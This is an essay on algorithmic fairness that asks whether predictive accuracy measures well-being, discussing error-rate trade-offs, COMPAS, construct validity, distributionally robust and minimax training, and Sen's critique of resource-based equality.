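# Is predictive accuracy a valid measure of well-being in fairness evaluations?

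## What accuracy measures and what a measure of justice is for

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat people and groups justly. Most of the work comes from computer science, and its standard tool is the fairness evaluation, in which a researcher or auditor runs a machine-learning system on data from two or more groups and compares how often its predictions are right for each group. Researchers have done this for speech recognisers, face recognisers and the risk scores that US courts use for defendants. They usually treat a large gap in accuracy as a sign of unfairness and a smaller gap as progress. Whether they are right to do so depends on what we should look at when judging that some people are worse off than others, which is an older question from political philosophy.

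A system can be equally accurate for two groups and still give one of them a worse experience. For example, a phone keyboard might correctly predict the next word four times in five both in messages written in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and in messages written in mainstream US English. The keyboard would be fair by the usual test, but many AAE speakers might still find its suggestions insulting. They might happily write a slang word to a friend and still dislike a company's software offering it to them first. Or the wrong suggestions might tend to be demeaning stereotypes for them and harmless nouns for everyone else.

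This case is hypothetical. It adapts an example from Lundgard's *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020), which suggested that AAE speakers might see accurate predictions as stereotyping or appropriation. Lundgard also allowed that they might welcome better predictions, since phones often flag AAE words as misspellings, and said that nobody had asked enough AAE speakers to know. The example shows that a prediction can be accurate without making the user better off, but not how often this happens.

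### Counting the mistakes

Predictive accuracy is the share of a system's predictions that match the recorded outcome. Researchers call this outcome the label, and it may not be what anyone ultimately cares about. For the keyboard, the label is the next word the person typed. For COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, it is a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) point out in *Measurement and Fairness* that this label doesn't account for false arrests and misses crimes that led to no arrest. A system could predict the label perfectly and still be wrong about who committed crimes.

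Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. A positive outcome means that the predicted event, such as a disease or an arrest, happened. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a positive outcome whom it misses. Calibration is a separate property, which requires that among people with the same score, the outcome be equally common in every group. The idea appears in course notes from the University of Toronto as "a 7 out of 10 is a 7 out of 10".

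Suppose a system either flags or leaves alone each person in two groups of 100. In each group, 50 people have a positive outcome.

| Quantity | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | Flagged, outcome positive | 40 | 32 |
| False positives | Flagged, outcome negative | 10 | 2 |
| False negatives | Not flagged, outcome positive | 10 | 18 |
| Correctly left alone | Not flagged, outcome negative | 40 | 48 |
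| Accuracy | Correct predictions out of 100 | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | False positives out of 50 negative outcomes | 20% | 4% |
| False negative rate | False negatives out of 50 positive outcomes | 20% | 36% |
| Calibration (of a flag) | Positive outcomes among people flagged | 80% (40 of 50) | 94% (32 of 34) |

An audit that compares only accuracy finds nothing wrong here. Whether something is wrong, and for whom, depends on what a flag leads to. If the system screens for a disease and a flag leads to treatment, Group B is worse off, because 18 of its 50 sick people go undiagnosed, compared with 10 in Group A. With the same error counts, if a flag leads to detention before trial, Group A is worse off, because the system wrongly flags 10 of its 50 members who would not have reoffended, compared with only 2 in Group B.

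Because positive outcomes are equally common in Groups A and B, nothing in the arithmetic prevents an engineer from equalising every row. That changes when the underlying rates differ. Imagine a Group C in which only 20 people out of 100 have a positive outcome, and give it the same error rates as Group A, 20% each way. The system then flags 16 people correctly and 16 wrongly. Accuracy is again 80%, but a flag is right only half the time, where in Group A it is right four times in five. Short of a perfect predictor, no adjustment removes the conflict. (A system that flagged nobody at all in Group C would also score 80%, while missing every single positive case. Accuracy can be a very uninformative number when the outcome is rare.)

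This conflict was behind the best-known quarrel in the field. Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both statements could be true. Jacobs and Wallach read the quarrel as a dispute about values conducted in mathematics, which made it harder for the people most affected to join in. Buijsman (2023) concludes in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* that developers need a substantive theory of justice to choose among the statistical criteria, since they cannot satisfy them all together.

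### The measure and the rule

Theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share benefits and burdens, distinguish between a measure and a rule. The measure is the kind of benefit or burden being compared, and the rule is how it should be distributed among people. For example, "equal income" combines the measure of income with the rule of equality. Lundgard complains that machine-learning researchers usually conflate the two under the name "fairness metric", and so take one or the other for granted. "Equal accuracy" combines predictive accuracy, as the measure, with equality, as the rule. A measure and a rule together make a fairness target, which engineers can build a system to meet and auditors can check.

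Different fairness targets can use the same measure. Say a company can ship one of two keyboards. The first is 80% accurate for both mainstream English and African American English (AAE), and the second is 90% accurate for mainstream English and 82% for AAE. A target of equal accuracy favours the first. John Rawls, the political philosopher whose work fairness researchers cite most, proposed the Difference Principle, which requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Applied to accuracy, it favours the second keyboard, which is more accurate for AAE. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source fairness-audit toolkit Fairlearn, describes another rule, a ceiling on every group's average error. Both keyboards or neither might pass, depending on the ceiling.

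People argue at length about these rules, but all of the rules compare the same measure. That measure leaves out the insult, so changing the rule would not correct the fault.

According to Lundgard, a measure of justice should capture, as far as possible, whatever contributes to people's well-being in their society, so that having more of what it measures goes with being better off. Many philosophers use "well-being" to mean happiness or satisfied preferences. Lundgard uses it more broadly, borrowing from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea of a conception that lets us compare how well off people would be under various conditions. This broad sense is also the useful one for the question of accuracy, because it leaves open what being well off consists in. Three families of measure are based on rival answers to that question.

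Resource measures are based on what people possess or can use. The simplest is income; Rawls's list of "primary goods" includes income and wealth but adds opportunities, rights and liberties. Capability measures are based on what people are really able to do and be, such as getting to work or keeping in touch with friends. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen brought them into the debate with a 1979 lecture. Welfare measures are based on happiness, the satisfaction of preferences, or utility.

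Philosophers choose among these families mainly by two criteria. The sensitivity criterion requires a measure of justice to respond to differences between people and between their social circumstances. Income does this poorly, because two people with the same salary count as equals even if one of them has a disability that is expensive to live with. The publicity criterion requires a measure to be open to public understanding, checking and comparison. Income and accuracy both meet it well. Anyone with the test data and access to the system can recompute an accuracy figure of 80% and get the same result.

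The criteria of publicity and sensitivity conflict to some degree. A measure that responds to more of a person's life needs more information about that life, some of it private and much of it hard for an outsider to verify. Rawls and his defenders have political reasons for keeping publicity when the two conflict. Lundgard, who mostly sides with Sen, argues that accuracy meets the publicity criterion but not the sensitivity criterion.

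### Where an insult fits among the harms

Fairness researchers call what happens to the insulted keyboard users a representational harm, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished from allocative harm in 2017. As *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) summarizes it, allocative harms occur when people in certain social groups unfairly lose access to important opportunities or resources, such as a job or a mortgage. Representational harms affect a group's standing in society through what others come to believe about it. A standard example is a search engine that returns mostly pictures of men for the word "doctor", even though this takes nothing away from any particular woman. Lundgard adds that redistributing resources can repair an allocative harm, but a representational harm arises from relations between people and may remain after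 everyone has an equal share.

Researchers classify gaps in accuracy differently. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and put performance gaps in their own category, quality-of-service harms, which covers systems that work worse for people of a particular race, gender or disability. Lundgard notes that other researchers have called differences in accuracy "allocational harms". Using that label assumes that accuracy is something people hold shares of, which is one of the points in dispute.

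The tools also favor harms that are easy to measure. Fairlearn's guide lists stereotyping among the harms a system can do, with suggested completions as its example, but describes the software as most applicable to allocation and quality of service because these are the easiest to measure. An auditor who ran the toolkit on the keyboard would learn the gap in correct suggestions but not how the suggestions felt to read. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines representational harms as real-world effects of what a system does with words, and offers the definition as groundwork for valid measurements. If this definition is right, comparing suggested words with typed ones cannot detect these harms, because it doesn't measure the effect on the reader.

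### What "valid" means

Social scientists use "valid" in a technical sense. They often study things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They call such a thing a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into a number an operationalisation. Construct validity is the extent to which the number captures the construct. For example, income is a common and plausible measure of socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of an artist with a large inheritance and almost no earnings.

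Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to fairness research, and one of their examples shows how a seemingly sensible measure can fail. US health systems used software to select the patients with the greatest needs for extra care. The software predicted patients' future costs instead, on the assumption that needier patients cost more. But patients with poor access to care run up lower bills for the same illness. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not in comparable health. The software could have predicted costs equally accurately for both groups and passed an audit, even though its label, cost, was a faulty measure of need.

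A good score on fresh test data therefore shows that a system predicts its label, but it does not establish validity. Jacobs and Wallach use "predictive validity" to mean that a measurement also predicts other things that should be related to the construct but were not built into the measurement. If keyboard accuracy tracked well-being, we should expect it to predict whether people keep using the keyboard, or what they say about it when asked.

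That is one of seven aspects of validity on their list, and most of the others also turn into plain questions about accuracy. Content validity asks for a measure that takes in everything relevant to the construct, and the insult is a candidate for something left out. Convergent validity is agreement with measures that already have a good record, for instance a careful survey of users. Discriminant validity fails when a number picks up something it shouldn't. A group's accuracy may depend heavily on how much of its writing went into the training data, and it would be strange to mistake that for how its members are doing. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the number: whether engineers who push accuracy up produce a world that anyone wants. (The remaining two are face validity, a sniff test for plausibility, and hypothesis validity, whether the measurements bear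 out interesting hypotheses about the construct.)

None of these yields a pass or a fail. Jacobs and Wallach hold that construct validity is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other models' output, takes the same view and treats validity as dependent on context. Accuracy might therefore be a decent guide to well-being in a dictation program but a poor one in a bail hearing. Its validity may also depend on the theory of well-being. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, one with several conflicting understandings, and ask researchers to state which they have in mind. Researchers should do the same for well-being, since accuracy may be a tolerable stand-in for well-being understood as resources but not as welfare. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct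 validity has had limited attention in the evaluation of AI systems.

### Three claims about accuracy

Much of the confusion over accuracy comes from sliding between claims that need quite different support.

At a minimum, accuracy describes a system. An engineer can report that a keyboard correctly predicts four words in five without having any opinion about the people typing. The report depends on the label and the test messages, but once those are fixed, it is either true or false.

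A stronger claim is that accuracy is a good that people receive. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) "view predictive accuracy as a resource to be allocated". The idea is still in use. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) models utility as the number of true positives, and notes that other work uses the system's loss, a numerical penalty for error. This is fairly natural for a keyboard, since a correct suggestion saves its user some typing. It is much less natural for a defendant, because a correct high risk score gives them nothing they would want more of. Even when correct predictions help people, it is odd to treat a group's accuracy as something each member receives. In Group A, eighty people got a correct prediction and twenty got a wrong one, so the 80% accuracy describes only the group.

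The third claim is that accuracy is a sign of how well people fare, as a thermometer reading is a sign of fever. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) takes roughly this position on language models. It proposes testing for "capability fairness", meaning performance that is equal across groups or justifiably different. ("Capability" here means what the model can do, not capability in Sen's sense.) The paper concedes that such tests are removed from real-world outcomes, but defends them because they are easier to create and because gaps in performance might be expected to lead to harms later.

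That expectation could be right even if accuracy had no value in itself, and it could be wrong even when accuracy is clearly good. For example, the keyboard may save an AAE speaker a hundred keystrokes a day and still leave them worse off overall. Construct validity bears on this third claim, and neither calculating error rates nor calling accuracy a resource can settle it.

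## The case for treating accuracy as a resource to be shared fairly

The idea of accuracy as a resource fits speech recognition well. People can dictate messages and search by voice if a recogniser transcribes their speech accurately, but otherwise they have to repeat themselves or type. How accurately it transcribes someone's speech can depend on their accent, and the company that trains it has some control over this. Hashimoto and colleagues start from this case and make the strongest argument for the resource view, because they explain how accuracy comes to be shared unequally and give engineers a way to change that.

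### How training for the average drives people away

Developers usually train a model by minimising its average loss, the numerical penalty for its errors. Every example counts equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 10% of a speech recogniser's users have a minority accent. Cutting their loss by five points lowers the average by half a point, while cutting everyone else's loss by one point lowers it by 0.9. If the model can't do both, training favours the majority, even though each minority user would have gained five times as much. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "representation disparity" for a good average alongside a badly served minority.

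Badly served users are more likely to quit and stop supplying data. The company then retrains the model on whoever is left. The minority is now a smaller share of the data, so the new model serves it worse, and more of its members quit.

The paper turns this loop into a simple model. Write $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ for the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $R_k(\theta^{(t)})$ for the group's risk, which is its average loss under the current model $\theta^{(t)}$. A retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, and it falls as risk rises. In each round $b_k$ new users also arrive:

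$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

The group's share of the next round's training data is its number of users divided by everyone's.

Very small differences in group size can grow quickly under this rule. Suppose a product has a single setting, which one group of users wants at −1 and another at +1, and each user's loss is the distance between the setting and what they want. If the first group has 501 members and the second 499, the setting with the lowest average loss is exactly −1, since any move towards +1 helps 499 people and hurts 501. This gives members of the first group no loss and members of the second a loss of 2. If the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, one of the retention functions in the paper, everyone in the first group stays but only about 13.5% of the second does. With 50 newcomers to each group per round, the second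 group's share of users drops from 49.9% to 17.6% in one round and to about 10% in the next.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a more general condition for this kind of collapse. A fair starting point is unstable if lowering one group's risk raises the others' risk enough, given how readily users leave. They also simulated a classifier that began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer examples, and after 500 rounds that group had almost disappeared from the data.

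The loop only occurs if dissatisfied people can leave. A defendant cannot opt out of COMPAS, and an employee may be stuck with whatever dictation program the employer bought. If unequal accuracy is unfair in those cases, it must be for some other reason.

### Training for the worst-off group

The proposed remedy is to minimise the risk of whichever group has it worst:

$$R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_k R_k(\theta)$$

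This formula does not depend on group size, so a group that makes up 1% of users determines the whole result if its risk is the highest. It is Rawls's Difference Principle applied to a model's loss instead of the goods he had in mind (whether his theory applies to a single product is a separate dispute). Hashimoto and colleagues also borrow Rawls's argument that the principle is stable over time because minorities consent to an arrangement that does its best for them and try to keep it going. Their retention model is a commercial version of this argument, in which people who get decent service stay. They concede that their approach also inherits the standard objections to Rawls, including that the principle is extremely risk-averse, and they leave that debate to others.

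One practical obstacle is that a company running a speech or translation service often doesn't know which users belong to which group, and may not know which groups to look for. Hashimoto and colleagues get around this with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the least favourable reweighting of its data.

Take every reweighting of the training examples that stays within a fixed distance $r$ of the original data, measured by a statistic called the chi-squared divergence. The robust risk, $R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r)$, is the model's average loss under the worst of these. Now suppose some unknown group makes up a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the data. Throwing out everyone else and keeping only that group is itself a reweighting, and its distance from the original is at most $(1/\alpha_k - 1)^2$. So as long as $r$ is at least that large, the worst reweighting must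 be at least as bad as the one that contains only this group:

$$R_k(\theta) \le R_{\text{dro}}(\theta; r_k), \qquad r_k = (1/\alpha_k - 1)^2$$

An engineer who reduces the right-hand side limits the group's risk without needing to know who is in it. The engineer only has to choose the smallest group size to protect. The distance is 16 for groups of at least 20% of users and 81 for groups of at least 10%.

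In training, the engineer picks a threshold $\eta$, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.01, and one with a loss of 1.0 contributes 0.25, or 25 times as much. If speakers with a minority accent produce most of the high-loss examples, training concentrates on those speakers.

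But garbled recordings can also cause high losses, and Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an attacker could feed in junk data that closely resembles a minority. The ceiling is tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss. It can be very loose when a well-served group has a small tail of extremely hard examples, and the procedure then focuses on that tail instead of the group that is worse off on average. DRO did well in a simulation where the groups were two tidy clusters. Training for the average lost accuracy on the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%, and at 75% even when the minority was only 1% of the data.

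### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people. They trained bigram models, which suggest the next word based only on the previous one, on tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African American English (AAE) and mainstream English. From these 366,361 tweets, the team made five mixtures, with AAE making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets, and trained two models on each, one for average loss and one with DRO.

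They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker used a mouse and an on-screen keyboard to copy ten tweets, all AAE or all mainstream, while one of the ten models offered suggestions. Fifty workers tried each combination of model and tweet type, giving 1,000 responses. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. They used the share who said yes as a proxy for retention.

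Retention was simulated because a live service would have cost too much to run. The researchers fed the survey answers into the retention model and computed what would happen over time. For the AAE tweets, median satisfaction was 3.7 with average-loss training and 4.0 with DRO, and the share of users who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the mainstream tweets. This pattern suits the resource view very well, because the worse-served group gained a lot and the other group lost little.

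The result is weaker evidence about AAE speakers than it looks. The researchers assigned workers to a type of tweet without asking about their own race or dialect, so the "minority users" were people copying AAE tweets, whether or not they spoke AAE themselves. Someone paid to copy a stranger's tweet may well be pleased when the software finishes a word, but that doesn't show whether AAE speakers would be pleased to see the same word in their own messages. The satisfaction figure also doesn't measure satisfaction with the suggestions specifically. The survey asked about that, but the researchers used the question to screen out careless workers. The published figure comes from a later question about how happy workers were with the "hit", meaning the paid task as a whole. Pay and the clumsy keyboard could both have affected the answers, although they were presumably similar for all ten models.

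Hashimoto and colleagues found it counterintuitive that satisfaction and retention were higher in the AAE condition under DRO, and looked for an explanation in the workers' written comments. The workers seemed to value a completed slang word more than a completed common one. The paper describes this as "a slight mismatch" between the training loss and human satisfaction. The mismatch may be slight here, but it matters for the resource view, because a count of correct predictions treats "the" and a long slang term as equal shares of the good, and this evidence suggests they are unequal.

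Hashimoto and colleagues also called their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminality and admissions. The high-loss "minorities" that DRO picks out may not be the demographic groups that have suffered from historical bias, so an engineer who relied on DRO could protect the wrong people.

### Why raise the floor instead of closing the gap

Some researchers now train and judge models by how well they perform for the group they predict least accurately. This approach is usually called minimax fairness because it aims to minimise the maximum error. Its main appeal is that it avoids a flaw in the more common target of equal accuracy, which engineers can meet by making a system worse for the people it serves well.

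In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) argue for preferring minimax to equality. Suppose a model has the same error rate, say 30%, for every group. The minimax model, which minimizes the highest group error, must then have a maximum error of 30% or less. So every group does at least as well under minimax as under equality, and if a group does strictly better, its extra errors under equality helped no one. They give the example of models that predict which children are at risk of harm at home. Nearly everyone in that population is disadvantaged, so raising one group's error to match another's can't be described as taking from the rich to give to the poor.

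Equalising errors across groups can make predictions much less accurate for every group. On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by both race and sex, their minimax model had a maximum group error of about 32.5%, and some groups' errors were as low as 29.5%. A standard method for equalising errors put every group between 38% and 39%. These are errors on the training data, so the gap could differ for new defendants. The equalising method may also have done badly partly because it is harder to optimise.

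The same approach can treat the two kinds of mistake separately, which weakens one objection to accuracy as a measure. A developer who thinks that wrongly flagging a defendant is worse than missing a reoffender can cap every group's false positive rate and minimise overall error under that cap. Minimising false positives alone wouldn't work, since a model that never flags anyone has none. On the COMPAS data, the highest false positive rate for any group was about 37% with no cap. Overall error was 39% with a cap of 5%, and 44% with a cap of zero. The resource view therefore doesn't depend on plain accuracy, because its defenders can use the error rate that matters most to the person affected.

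Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, try to set out the philosophical argument that technical papers mostly cite in passing. Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position, would make the worst position as good as possible. Barsotti and Koçer apply this to algorithms. Suppose one speech recogniser is 95% accurate for most accents and 60% for a few, while another is 85% and 80% accurate for the same groups. Somebody who didn't know what accent they would have might well choose the second. Barsotti and Koçer also object to targets that demand parity between groups: the choice among such targets is arbitrary, the developer must know everyone's group, parity can make one group worse off without making another better off, and correcting for one characteristic may create unfairness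 along another.

Two steps in their argument need more support. They define a fair model as one that "does not make more systematic errors for any sub-group" than for others. Read literally, this definition requires parity, so it would favour a recogniser with 80% accuracy for everyone over the one with 85% and 80%, which is the levelling down they set out to avoid. They also claim, with little argument, that maximising the lowest utility is equivalent to minimising the largest error for a predictive model. This claim is their step from resource to well-being. Their own example, credit, gives it some support, because errors in either direction can hurt applicants. A borrower whom the bank wrongly judges safe may take a loan they cannot repay, but an applicant who is correctly refused still goes without the money.

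Barsotti and Koçer, who work at the Dutch bank ING, recommend label-free minimax training for lending, although Hashimoto and colleagues said it was unsuitable there. Barsotti and Koçer rely on research suggesting that people who suffer systematic errors are likely to have characteristics that put them at a disadvantage. If that holds for a bank's applicants, those for whom the model's loss is high are roughly the right people to protect. A bank could check this only by collecting some of the demographic data that the method is supposed to do without.

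### Unequal accuracy as an injustice in itself

The arguments so far value accuracy for its effects, since people who get better predictions get better service and stay. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) argue that a model's unequal performance can be unjust whatever its effects. They hold that predictions are subject to their own norms of justice, separate from the norms for decisions based on them, and that engineers are responsible for meeting the norms for predictions. They disagree both with those who say engineers should forget abstract fairness criteria and help build just societies, and with those who say engineers should make models perform well and leave social costs to policy-makers.

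Lazar and Stone's principle is that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for systematically advantaged ones. This is close to minimax fairness, but it limits how much advantaged groups can lose. If a speech recogniser is 95% accurate for an advantaged group and 80% for a disadvantaged one, and the developer could reach 94% and 88%, keeping the first version is unjust by either standard. If the only alternative is 82% and 81%, minimax fairness requires the switch because the lower accuracy rises by a point. Lazar and Stone's principle presumably doesn't, because the advantaged group would lose thirteen points for the other to gain one. The two standards also differ in whom they protect. Minimax training helps whichever group has the highest loss, which might be wealthy foreign executives with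 unusual accents, while Lazar and Stone's principle depends on a group's standing in society.

The argument for the principle rests on the claim that tools for describing the world, from sensors to medical research to the census, have historically treated the experience of advantaged people as normal, and so work better for them. This helps keep the advantage in place. One example is exam-invigilation software that works worse for students with darker skin, in part because cameras treat lighter skin as the norm. An engineer who prioritises performance for disadvantaged groups partly repairs this pattern and avoids contributing to it.

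Lazar and Stone say that a gap is worse when its origin is more objectionable and when the organisation behind the model is more powerful. A gap that no one could avoid is less serious or may be innocent. For example, if more members of one group fall near the borderline between repaying a loan and defaulting, even the best possible model will make more mistakes about them. Lazar and Stone make the same point in reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden, who tests fairness criteria on highly idealised cases. In Hedden's case, they say, a statistical artefact explains the whole gap, nothing is at stake and there is no background injustice, so it is not surprising that the unequal performance seems harmless. The judgement may change when the gap has a different cause, something is at stake and there is background injustice.

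Lazar and Stone give two reasons to assess predictions themselves and not just the decisions based on them. First, they worry about circularity. If a judge justifies detaining someone by pointing to a prediction, it is awkward for the assessment of that prediction to depend on the decisions it will lead to. Second, they fear that engineers who tune predictions to bring about the society they favour will bypass the democratic process. They suggest testing a model across a range of reasonable decision thresholds and leaving the choice of threshold to people with the authority to make it.

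This gives the defender of accuracy an answer for the defendant who cannot leave, since a gap in accuracy can be unjust even if no user ever quits. But the paper's abstract says the criticism holds "independently of its downstream effects", and Lazar calls the principle political as opposed to welfarist. Accuracy matters here because unequal performance expresses and sustains an unjust order, which it could do even if accuracy didn't track how well anyone lives. Someone who accepts the whole argument therefore has a reason to audit accuracy by group, but still has no reason to treat the audit as a measure of well-being. Lazar and Stone also say that justice in outcomes and procedures matters more.

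### Loopholes in the best deal for the worst-off

Critics within language technology raise a different objection. They accept that accuracy is the thing to distribute, but argue that the rule of "the best performance for the worst-off" is so permissive that companies can use it to defend practices that widen inequality.

Suppose a company builds a Danish speech recogniser and trains it on people in their twenties from the largest cities, who adopt new products early and give quick feedback. The company says that fast development will eventually benefit older and rural Danes. This resembles the Difference Principle, which allows inequalities that help the least advantaged. But the later version for everyone else may never come, or may work badly because their speech differs. A second practice, evaluating a product on a representative sample of its current users, looks fairer, but the sample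 will contain few older people if the product has already put them off. Critics of these practices would instead require roughly equal performance across groups. They argue that the size of the gap itself matters, because early users' enthusiasm sets everyone's expectations, and people who get much less than they were promised give up. They add that large gaps are often a sign that a model has learned quirks of one group's language that will not carry over to others.

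On the first practice, a defender can reply that the company has misread the Difference Principle, which permits an inequality only if it makes the least advantaged as well off as they could be. A plan to expand later doesn't meet that condition. This reply is correct, but the principle is harder to enforce than equal accuracy, which an auditor can check from a single test. The auditor would have to know what the worst-served group would have had under the alternatives, and usually only the company can provide that information.

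The second practice is harder to defend against. Worst-group risk ignores group size, so a defender can fairly say that a sample dominated by young users was never the right test. But the group still has to appear in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can control the worst group's risk once that group has almost no chance of appearing in the sample. Older Danes who never tried the product, or who left years ago, have no loss for DRO to upweight. Neither equality nor minimax fixes this. The developer would need to spend money and do fieldwork to recruit would-be users for the test set.

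The disagreement over the gap itself is partly empirical. In the retention model, people decide whether to stay based only on their own risk. If that is true, improving accuracy for the worst-served users is enough to keep them. If they leave because they are disappointed that others are served better, the gap drives the feedback loop and the case for equality is stronger. The autocomplete experiment can't settle this, since each worker saw only one system.

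Defenders can also narrow the loophole without accepting levelling down. A plain minimax rule considers only the error of the worst-off group, so it can rank two models equally even if the second-worst group fares much worse under one of them. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) adds a tie-breaker that selects, among the models that are best for the worst-off group, the one with the lowest error for the second-worst. A company could then no longer justify neglecting rural Danes on the ground that another group fared even worse and could not be helped further.

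### Worst-group accuracy since 2025

Researchers still use worst-group training widely, but often for groups that contain no people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts a language model's prompts by difficulty and trains for the worst bin. *RobustDebias* (2026) targets social bias, but its groups consist of sentences, such as those with gendered language or religious terms. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to codebooks, random tables that convert audio into targets for a speech model to predict. The purely worst-case version had an average word error rate of 9.1% across five languages, slightly worse than the 8.9% from weighting all codebooks equally. A softened version, which penalised extreme weights, reached 8.4%. Worst-group training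 is a useful engineering tool, but its success with codebooks is no evidence that accuracy is a good that people are owed.

The most relevant recent work applies the method to speech again. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. Because the groups were known, they could start from group DRO, which gives each group a weight and raises it whenever the group's loss is high. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO increased the error for the worst-served language in seven of 14 settings and the average error in all 14.

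The cause was that group DRO gives more weight to languages with higher loss, and a higher loss didn't always mean worse recognition. The standard loss for this kind of recogniser grows with the length of a recording and varies with the sounds and structure of a language. Spanish had many long recordings and therefore high losses, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the languages the system handled best. Bartelds and colleagues corrected for this by matching the total length of audio in each batch and slowing the growth of any weight that was already large. Their method lowered the worst language's error in all 14 settings, by up to 47.1%, and gave the best average error in 13 of them.

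In the setting with the largest gain, the worst-served language was Cantonese, and its character error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. This is a large improvement if accuracy is a resource to be shared, but a Cantonese speaker trying to dictate a message now gets a transcript that is about half wrong instead of almost all wrong, and both may be useless. Bartelds and colleagues say that the gains may make recognition useful for more languages, but that much work remains before it is practical. Worst-group training treats a point of accuracy near the bottom of the scale the same as one further up, though the first may be worth nothing to the user and the second may make the product usable.

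Even a correct worst-group figure depends on the recorded outcomes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that when the data are biased, a model that predicts them accurately can be systematically wrong about a group, and that nobody can detect this from the data without knowing how the bias arose. DRO would also miss such a group, treating its members as well served because their losses would be low.

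## The case that accuracy is insensitive to how people live

Equal accuracy and minimax fairness both treat groups with the same accuracy as equally well served. Sen's *Equality of What?* (1979) criticizes a similar assumption, that people with the same goods are equally well off. Lundgard adapts Sen's argument to object to accuracy, though some parts of it apply to accuracy better than others.

### A disabled man with an ordinary income

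Sen tested theories of equality on hard cases, including one in which a disabled man gets half as much happiness from any given income as another man, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of happiness, will give the disabled man less money because the other man gets more happiness from it. Someone who wants everyone to be equally happy will give the disabled man more. Under Rawls's Difference Principle, he gets neither more nor less on account of his disability, because the principle compares people by their primary goods, and he has as many of those as anybody else.

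Rawls had defended setting aside hard cases such as disability, arguing that they can "distract our moral perception" by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answered that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem went well beyond hard cases. People's needs differ with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require.

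Sen argued that Rawls's framework contains an element of "fetishism" because it treats goods as advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between a person and goods. In Lundgard's example, a train ticket gets most people to work but is useless to a wheelchair user whose station has no ramp. Happiness is also a relation between a person and goods, but Sen didn't think it was the right one. A disabled man might be cheerful by nature, or expect so little that small things delight him, and so be as happy as anyone else while still unable to get about. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to do, such as move around, feed themselves or take part in the life of their community.

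Conversion is the step from having a good to being able to do something with it. Sen accepted that if people were very alike, it wouldn't matter much whether we measured goods or capabilities, since everyone would convert goods at about the same rate. His objection therefore depends on the factual claim that people convert goods at very different rates.

The same accuracy can also affect users of software differently. Suppose a man and a woman each take a minute to dictate a 100-word message, and the software gets 90 words right for both. The man fixes the ten mistakes by hand at two seconds each and finishes in 80 seconds. The woman can't use her hands, so she fixes each mistake by voice, which takes 15 seconds, and finishes in 210 seconds. An audit of accuracy would show no difference between them. To finish as quickly as the man, she would need software that made only about 1.3 mistakes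 in her 100 words, an accuracy of nearly 99%.

### Exclusion is not a shortage

Conversion explains why one person may need more of a good than another, but in other cases more of the good would not address the problem. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, complained that egalitarian philosophers were preoccupied with dividing up things like income and happiness, and had lost touch with what egalitarian movements ask for. Gay and lesbian people wanted to appear in public without shame or fear of violence. Disabled people wanted accessible jobs and public spaces, and an end to stereotypes of them as pathetic. Anderson concluded that equality is a relation in which people owe each other respect and justification, and that redistributing goods alone cannot secure it.

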